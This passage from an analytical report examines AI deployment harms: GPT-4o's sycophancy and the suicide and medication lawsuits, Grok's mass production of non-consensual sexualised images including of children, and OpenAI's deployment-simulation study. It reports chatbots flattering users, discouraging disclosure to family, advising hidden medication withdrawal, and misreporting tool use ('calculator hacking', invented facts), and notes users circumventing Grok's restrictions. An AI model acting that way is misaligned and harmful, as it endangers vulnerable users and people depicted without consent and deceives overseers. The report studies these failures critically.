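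Krueger told the *Times* that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her tests support this claim, at least for the 2020 model, since one employee found the dangerous answers without a public trial. The tests do not show that she or anyone else predicted how many people would confide in ChatGPT. OpenAI said in its account of the April update that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

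OpenAI had, however, already begun to study the subject. In 2024 invited testers of a new, more human-sounding voice told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI's researchers then worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to survey more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and follow 981 people who used it daily for a month. The voice didn't matter, though the researchers had expected it to. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or lonely and troubled people may have turned to the chatbot more. Either way, OpenAI had reason to distrust an A/B test that counted frequent use as success.

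### Counting people in distress

After August 2025 a team under Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, analysed a statistical sample of conversations. OpenAI published the resulting estimates in October. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report two of them, and Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* gives the third:

| What the conversations contained | Share of users | Number of people, if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users |
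|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap, so the numbers should not be added together.

At such low rates, small errors have a large effect. If human or automated reviewers found every real case of possible psychosis but also wrongly flagged one healthy user in 5,000, they would report 0.07% when the true figure was 0.05%. They could also miss people who hide their symptoms or whose delusions sound reasonable in a single message. Mental health professionals told the *Times* that OpenAI might be understating the risk. They cited studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking, though this range measures vulnerability, not how many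 people are ill in a given week.

The estimates don't show whether ChatGPT caused the distress. In any group of 800 million people, many will have psychosis or think about suicide, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot. To find out whether ChatGPT made them worse, researchers would need to know how they were before and what would have happened without it. Heidecke's team also took its sample after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, a less sycophantic model, so the estimates don't measure how many people were in distress before the change.

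An A/B test could reveal the effect of a particular version if the developer measured distress as well as ratings. But it would have to be large. Suppose that a new version raises the share of users with signs of psychosis from 0.07% to 0.08%. With 100,000 people in each group, the expected counts are 70 and 80, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

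7.84 × (0.0007 + 0.0008) / 0.0001² ≈ 1.2 million people.

(The 7.84 comes from the chosen levels of power and significance.) Few drug trials could recruit that many people, but they make up only 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users. If everyone then received the new version, the increase of 0.01 percentage points would affect 80,000 people. OpenAI therefore had enough users both to cause harm on this scale and to detect it. Such a test would still expose over a million people to a version that might make some of them ill, so they would need protection that an ordinary product test does not provide.

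OpenAI could have learned much of what it did from the October estimates without releasing anything new. It already had the conversations and could have drawn a similar sample in 2024. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had gone through mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Its journalists found these cases through ordinary reporting, without access to the company's records.

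### GPT-5 and the users who preferred GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It agreed with users less readily and pushed back against delusions. The company said an October update made it better at recognising distress and calming conversations. OpenAI also began searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, encouraged users to take breaks during long sessions, and introduced alerts for parents.

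Outside researchers found that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared the two models, and Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition. The MIT laboratory that had earlier worked with OpenAI found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises, although it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Somebody could have run these closed tests on GPT-4o before its release. They measure the quality of answers and cannot show how many fewer people came to harm.

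Vasan also found that GPT-5 failed to detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. This is a serious gap because OpenAI had acknowledged, after the Raine family sued, that its safeguards could "degrade" in long exchanges. Microsoft had found a related weakness in Bing two years earlier. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

Some users hated the change because they found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend, and OpenAI soon let paying customers use GPT-4o again. In mid-October, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier. Users could choose its personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it, which OpenAI had banned in the Replika period. The same month, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting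 with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

People who miss GPT-4o were not necessarily harmed by it. Some may have found comfort in a warm chatbot, and others liked its style. But their protests, like the A/B test in April, indicated to OpenAI that users preferred the more flattering model, and by then the company knew much more about the risk. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February, more than nine months after the rollback.

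### What the families and states allege

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Adam had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it about suicide. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* describes the parents' argument that OpenAI could have stopped such conversations with the technology it used to block requests for copyrighted material. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames any harm on Adam's "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he tried to get around its safeguards.

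Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. The plaintiffs' central claim is that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before April 2025, which supports a small part of the claim but does not show that anyone had predicted deaths. Five of the first eight cases concern people who died, aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

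San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped 12 cases against OpenAI in February 2026 and paused them until a trial judge took over. The group had grown to 33 by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The family's 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, died by suicide. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him to believe life was suffering. Meetali Jain, who founded the organisation, accused OpenAI of treating the public "like guinea pigs".

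The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop her medication without a doctor's approval and told her not to mention it at an appointment. She died in February, the day before OpenAI removed the model. Like the Raines, her parents compare the company's treatment of safety and copyright. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that OpenAI's rules for its models firmly prohibit reproducing copyrighted text but give less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. OpenAI's spokesman called the case heartbreaking. He said that ChatGPT should not replace medical care and that newer models were better at recognising emergencies.

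The states have focused on what OpenAI told the public. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight other states in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, and of using sycophancy to make people dependent on its product. If the accusations are true, they weaken any argument that users knowingly accepted the risk. OpenAI warned in a line on its website that ChatGPT could make mistakes, but it did not tell a 15-year-old or his parents that the chatbot might encourage despair.

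Other lawsuits concern people who took no part in the ChatGPT conversations at issue. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's estate has sued separately in federal court, and in April 2026 the judge refused to dismiss that suit in favour of the one in state court. The ruling was procedural. The judge decided only that the two cases differed enough to continue side by side, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

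Relatives of people killed or wounded in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University have also sued OpenAI over the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Much of the law in these cases may depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

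| Lawsuits | Latest reported position |
|---|---|
| 33 coordinated cases in California's state courts, including those of the Raine and Adams families | Families still pursuing their claims on 1 December 2026 |
| Soelberg's estate, in federal court | Allowed to continue in April 2026 |
| Florida State University shooting | OpenAI asked the court in November 2026 to dismiss the amended claims |
| Nine states | Filed in June and October 2026 |
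| Tumbler Ridge school shooting, 41 cases | OpenAI asked for dismissal in November 2026; hearing on moving the case to Canada set for 17 December |

The first row comes from KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, which describes the families as still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports the latest development in Florida. None of these developments establishes that ChatGPT caused a death.

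The Tumbler Ridge cases differ from the others because OpenAI had noticed the user before the attack. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the Canadian town, six of them at its secondary school. OpenAI's safety system had flagged conversations about gun violence, and the company had closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says that the case did not meet its threshold for reporting, that it had no legal duty to report, and that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Better monitoring would not have settled this disagreement, because OpenAI already had the information and had to decide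 whom to tell.

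## Grok's image editing and the people in the pictures, 2025 to 2026

In late December 2025, large numbers of users on the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs that others had posted. Grok often complied and published the results from its own account. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok and owns X, restricted the image editing feature twice in January 2026. By then Grok had posted between 1.8 million and 3 million sexualised images, according to two separate estimates. Unlike the users in most of the ChatGPT cases, who had chosen to talk to the chatbot, most of the people in these pictures had not asked Grok for anything.

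### From the edit button to the January restrictions

Anyone on X can use Grok by mentioning its account in a reply, and Grok replies publicly. xAI also runs Grok as a separate app and website, where users decide whether to share what they make. In August 2025, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for nude and other adult images to the website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a briefing by the European non-profit AI Forensics.

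Requests for Grok's public account to put women in bikinis multiplied during December, and X then added a button for editing any image on the platform. An AFP report, carried in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, says the button appeared just before Christmas, but Holyrood reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, dates it to 29 December.

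Demand rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many.

| Date in January 2026 | Restriction | What users could still do |
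|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 | Only paying subscribers could have Grok's account on X make or edit images | Subscribers could still have people undressed, and anyone could use the separate app |
| 14 | Grok's account would no longer put real people in bikinis or other revealing clothes, even for subscribers; X also blocked some image generation by country | The app and website still made sexual images in private |

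The *Times* dates the first restriction to 8 January, while Nolan (2026) reported Grok's announcement of it on the 9th. TechSpot pointed out that people who didn't pay could still edit images in the app. X's safety team announced the second restriction in a statement that DW quoted.

AI Forensics found that subscribers had made 22% of the images before the first restriction and nearly all of them afterwards. It accused X of charging for the capability instead of removing it. The criticism is fair, although excluding non-subscribers, who had made the other 78%, greatly reduced the number of images.

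In late December about half of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing, and by 13 or 14 January fewer than 10% did. AI Forensics took this drop as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards, though it did not identify them. The restriction X announced on 14 January still had gaps. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make swimwear pictures of real people on the morning of 15 January. A week later the *Times* found that Grok mostly ignored requests to put people in bikinis but would put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images after reporters told it that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

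xAI could have acted sooner. By 3 January Grok's account had posted "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", according to Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. The account mostly publishes text that the chatbot generates, so the post is a poor guide to what xAI's staff were doing. But the complaints were public by then, and the first restriction came five days later. At the *Times*' estimate of about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, Grok posted roughly a million more in that time.

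### How researchers counted the images

Bouchaud (2026) published the first large study, *Grok Unleashed*, for AI Forensics. He used a Google model to classify 20,000 of Grok's images and checked 100 by hand. Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), analysed one day of Grok's output for a Bloomberg report, which The Star published as *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The *Times* and the CCDH both estimated totals.

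| Who counted | Period | Sample | Share sexualised | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing | No total |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Images posted by Grok's account | About 85% | 6,700 an hour |
| *New York Times* | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | At least 41%, counting only women | 1.8 million |
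| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images, chosen at random | 65%, counting men, women and children | Just over 3 million |

The differences come largely from what each researcher counted. The CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that the CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the requests, or try to establish consent. Its 3 million images must therefore include some of adults who wanted to see themselves in a bikini. These were probably a small minority, because Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the people who mentioned Grok in a reply were replying to somebody else's post. But that figure covers ordinary questions as well as image requests, and the author of a post is not always the person in the photograph.

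The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats the estimate as a minimum and assumes that every image meets the legal definition. The 101 images are serious even without extrapolation. Bouchaud's own sample included 30 images of girls and young women in minimal clothing, and some of the children Grok depicted looked younger than five.

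### Warnings before the button

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media published a story headlined "Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X". *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies people use to make such images, cites the story. A public report of this misuse was therefore available to xAI seven months before the surge.

Abuse of similar tools was also well known. Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for fake pornography of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, and the United States passed the Take It Down Act against such images in 2025. According to AI Forensics, xAI itself had signed the safety chapter of a voluntary European code for AI developers, which commits signatories to identify risks from child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

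Competitors already had safeguards. When Bloomberg gave ChatGPT the same kind of request, it replied that it could not edit photographs of real people into "sexualised attire". This shows that a developer could build an image editor that recognised the request, though one refusal does not prove that ChatGPT always refuses. Vergnolle cites a *Washington Post* report that xAI's team for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of monthly users.

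A closed test would have found this failure almost at once because, according to AI Forensics, Grok complied with simple, direct requests. Even if it had complied with only one in 20, a tester making 59 requests would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one succeed. The test would have taken an afternoon and harmed nobody, since testers could have used photographs of consenting adults or of people who do not exist.

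### What the public taught xAI

Public use showed how many people wanted such images and how quickly a joke by X's owner could increase their number. It also showed kinds of cruelty that a small test team might not have imagined. Futurism recounts that strangers used Grok to edit pictures of women, putting them in bikinis with swastikas on them. One user asked Grok to make a cancer survivor look bald, as if she were ill. An influencer who calls herself BBJess said the images of her got worse after she objected.

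A closed test could not have predicted those numbers, but xAI did not need them to decide against releasing the feature in this form. Such numbers help a developer weigh a rare harm against a common benefit. Here a plain request was enough to produce the harm. To learn how people would use an image editor, xAI could have begun with a limited release to adults who edited only their own photographs.

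The problem was also easy to notice on X, where every image appeared in public. Images made on Grok's app and website could stay private, so their victims may never learn that they exist. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations from the app and website and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, some of it involving people who might have been minors.

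X's commercial measures looked strong throughout. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. As in OpenAI's A/B test, harmful use counted towards a measure of activity that the company treated as a sign of success.

### Why consent to the terms does not help the person depicted

The defences developers usually have for testing in public don't apply to a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads to Grok. Those defences are that users accept the terms, can stop at any time, and get something useful in return.

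xAI's terms make users responsible for what they generate. Many of the people in the pictures had X accounts and had accepted X's terms, but someone who posts a photograph from a bar has not agreed that strangers may have it undressed. That is what happened to Maddie, a 23-year-old student who spoke to Bloomberg. Two users had Grok remove her boyfriend from a picture and replace her clothes, first with a bikini and then with dental floss. In other cases teenagers had posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless, such as to show them as a ballerina. They were users, yet they had no say in what adults requested next under the same post.

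The people in the pictures could not stop the experiment either. Mikomi, a costume performer, told Bloomberg that neither posting a refusal nor blocking Grok worked. She could not leave X because her work depended on it, and leaving might not have helped, since other people could still edit photographs of her. People also gain nothing from an image editor that others use against them, whereas a pedestrian may benefit from a self-driving car that brakes sooner than a human driver.

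### Images that stay after the fix

Restricting Grok prevents new images but does not remove existing ones, whereas users got better answers the day after OpenAI withdrew its most flattering version of GPT-4o. On 15 January, the day after X's second restriction, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still public. If the sample was typical, about 6,700 such images were still up. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it.

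Victims had to find the images and ask X to take them down. Maddie and her friends reported the images of themselves and got no reply. When Maddie reported another post by one of the users responsible, X told her it broke no rules. Grok's replies to victims often included an apology and a promise to remove their images, but many of the images stayed up.

According to AI Forensics, X also compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abusive images. This helps detect copies, but a picture newly generated by Grok has no fingerprint on file until somebody finds and reports it, and by then other people may have saved it. In June 2026, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

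Traces of an image can remain online even after it is successfully removed. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in such material or associated with it. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from sites that had gone offline. These cases are not specific to Grok, but the people it depicted may face the same problems. The earlier calculation of exposure counted each harm once, when it happened, but an intimate image can cause new harm whenever another employer, classmate or relative sees it.

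### "Anyone using Grok to make illegal content"

Musk responded to the criticism by saying that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. This is the best argument for xAI, because the user chooses the photograph, knows that the person in it has not agreed, and writes the request. The same user could make the image with ordinary photo-editing software, and few people would blame the software's maker. Punishing users who abuse Grok also leaves everyone else free to use it.

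xAI's product decisions also affected how many images appeared. On the day Oh studied, Grok made 6,700 undressing images an hour, while the other five leading sites averaged 79. People already had tools for making such pictures, but made far fewer until Grok let them do it for free, with a one-sentence request and in front of an audience. The numbers fell again when xAI changed the product. xAI received every request on its own computers and could have refused it, whereas a maker of photo-editing software usually can't see what its customers are doing. Grok also published the images it made. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specialises in online sex crimes, told Bloomberg that Grok was not a passive publisher because it created the image.

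Punishing users would also have been impractical as the main safeguard, because it happens after the image has been made. It would also have had to reach many people. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 users, an average of fewer than three each, so X could not have solved the problem by banning a few persistent offenders.

Users who defeat a reasonable safeguard deserve more of the blame than someone who types a plain request and gets what they asked for. In January 2026, 404 Media reported on a Telegram channel whose members kept finding ways around Grok's restrictions, and guides to doing so were still circulating in June. Taylor Wessing quoted xAI's defence that Grok refused anything illegal and that "adversarial hacking" sometimes produced something unexpected. That may describe the Telegram channel, but not most of what happened around New Year.

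### Investigations still open in December 2026

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened an investigation two days later. India's technology ministry ordered X to remove unlawful content, review Grok and report back, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. French authorities added the deepfakes to an existing investigation of X. By March, prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise the company's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites. In the United States, plaintiffs have accused xAI of leaving out standard safeguards and of training Grok on child sexual abuse material. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and by then the owner of xAI, put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million as it prepared to go public.

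Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal case against X on 12 January. Three days later Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new restrictions but kept the case open to find out what had gone wrong. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) records that Ofcom narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom set aside the duties to protect child users after X fixed its age checks for pornography, whose fault was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By the start of December it had not issued a provisional finding.

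The European Commission opened its case on 26 January, asking whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform, as the Digital Services Act requires (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle, who has studied X's three annual risk reports, says that none assessed Grok and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not decided the case when she wrote on 3 December. AI Forensics noted in January that the Act did not cover Grok's own website and app, so pressure on X could leave the same capability available there.

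The scandal led the EU to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems whose purpose is to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* explains that the ban also covers systems sold without "reasonable safety measures" against such images, so a developer cannot avoid the ban by advertising its product as a general image editor. As the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were protecting users from these tools. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that removing content after the harm was "not nearly enough", according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced the one that already required X to assess the risk.

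## Testing without live users: OpenAI's deployment simulation, 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI reported how well deployment simulation had predicted the behaviour of its recent models in ChatGPT. The method gives past users' conversations to an unreleased model, which writes new replies. The simulations were good at predicting which faults would become much more or less common, but some forecasts were badly wrong. Other testers have used AI models or paid contractors to play the user. These methods spare the public some exposure to untested models, but none can measure how a chatbot affects a real person over weeks of use.

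### How a replay works

Williams and colleagues work in six steps:

1. They pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. They remove the old model's reply and everything after it.
3. The candidate, which is the model awaiting release, writes a new reply in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
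4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
5. An AI grader checks the replies for each known fault. The share of faulty replies is the forecast.
6. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

Suppose someone has exchanged ten messages with GPT-5.2 about a sore knee. The simulation removes GPT-5.2's last reply and has GPT-5.4 write a new one, which the person never sees.

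The last step lets readers see how wrong the forecasts were. Most safety scores can't be checked this way because they don't predict how often anything will happen in use. The replayed conversations are also realistic enough that GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as for genuine conversations.

### Four models and 20 faults

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and programmers' use through the API. They also left out any conversation with an attached file, so the results don't cover,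 for example, someone who uploads a medical report and asks what it means.

The researchers tracked 20 faults. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as sexual material, help with violent crime, or replies that reinforce a delusion. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies, so if it misses some kind of harm, it will miss it in both, and the forecast will still look accurate.

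For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in use. The study relies on the April forecasts. OpenAI's summary for a general audience, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the forecasts pre-registered without mentioning the revision.

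### What the simulation got right

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used a set of hard prompts that OpenAI already relied on in launch decisions, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. This set covered only nine of the harmful-content faults. The other method was to assume that each fault would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

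| What the researchers compared | Simulation | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, where a fault became at least 1.5 times more or less common (three releases) | 12 of 13 right | Hard prompts: 7 of 13 right |
| Direction of change, all cases (three releases) | 20 of 27 right | Hard prompts: 16 of 27 right |
| Rate for GPT-5.4 | Closer for 6 of 9 faults | Hard prompts: closer for 3 |
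| Rate for GPT-5.4 | Closer for 11 of 20 faults | No change: closer for 9 |

The 12 out of 13 is the study's best result. Ordinary conversations can be a better guide than difficult ones because a model can get worse on a few notorious prompts while improving on what people usually ask. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, unsafe answers to the hard prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in real use the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. The simulation had correctly predicted a fall.

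The comparison is a little unfair to the hard prompts, though. Three of their six errors concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer, so the prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts 7 out of 10.

The evidence that the simulation estimates rates better than the hard prompts is also weaker than it first looked. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, were closer for 7 of 9 faults, but the overall advantage could easily have been luck (p = 0.13, the probability of a result at least this good if the methods were equally accurate). The April forecasts did much better (p = 0.006), but after seeing the outcome, the researchers found a mistake in how they had calculated the hard prompts' estimates. Correcting it raised p to 0.047, and they advise readers not to treat that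 result as confirmation.

### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct. On average, the simulation did no better than guessing that nothing would change (p = 0.66), because a few large errors outweighed its successes.

| Fault (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
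|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers' audit later found it in a simulation of that release, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. This is the study's only example of finding a new fault, and the fault was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear. Instead, it became three times as common as with GPT-5.2, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

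The last two rows of the table are closest to the harms in the GPT-4o lawsuits. The simulation predicted that both faults would become slightly rarer, but both became more common, and encouragement of emotional dependence more than doubled. A manager relying on these forecasts would have had no reason to delay GPT-5.4 because of either fault.

OpenAI argues that a developer most needs to predict large changes, and the simulation did better on those. It beat the no-change guess for 8 of the 11 faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. But the researchers could sort the faults this way only after the release, and before it a developer has only the forecasts. Eight of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those eight faults moved in the predicted direction. For the other three (invented facts,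 calculator hacking and harassment), the simulation forecast a fall but the rate rose. To predict direction, the researchers compared one simulation with another, which reduces this problem because some errors affect both simulations equally.

The typical error was modest, with OpenAI reporting a median factor of 1.5 across the three releases. For a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, the forecast might therefore be 15 or about 7. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is high partly because some faults are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, their published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for guessing that rates would not change.

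### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. To separate these causes, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 again after its release, using conversations from its own users. Any remaining difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation. The difference between the two simulations measured the effect of the change in conversations.

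The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. The researchers think the main reason was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since corrected. With a perfect simulation of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the simulation, even though they can't collect future conversations in advance. But the four models were similar, and people probably used them in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same accuracy for a model with very different abilities.

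Many faults varied more from week to week within a single model than from one release to the next. OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so the variation may not all come from users. The researchers suggest replaying only the newest conversations.

Simulating tool use is harder than simulating chat, because a model that writes software may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task, and the files will have changed by the time of the replay. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the damage that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another AI model simulate the tools' responses, using 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to its coding agent. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one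 only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model a copy of the code from the right date, the original session, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services, the share rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

### Faults too rare to find

A replay supplies the large number of trials in the exposure formula that closed tests usually lack, without harming anyone. But the number is still finite, and OpenAI says its simulations could not measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

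Finding a new kind of fault takes more cases than measuring a known one, because somebody has to recognise that scattered replies have something in common. For their audit of GPT-5.4 after release, Williams and colleagues assumed that they would spot any new fault with at least ten examples among roughly 700,000 sampled replies. They also allowed for up to ten different new faults and wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. To be that sure of seeing ten examples, they had to expect about 20:

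20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.00286%, or one reply in 35,000.

They found no new fault at or above this rate. But if each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users received just one reply a week, a fault at that rate would occur about 23,000 times a week. That may be acceptable for calculator hacking but not for advice that puts someone's life in danger, so OpenAI still recommends red-teaming and tests aimed at rare disasters.

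### What outsiders can do with WildChat

Only the developer has its users' recent conversations, so the researchers tested whether outsiders could use the method by repeating it with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its contributors had agreed to let their chats be published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

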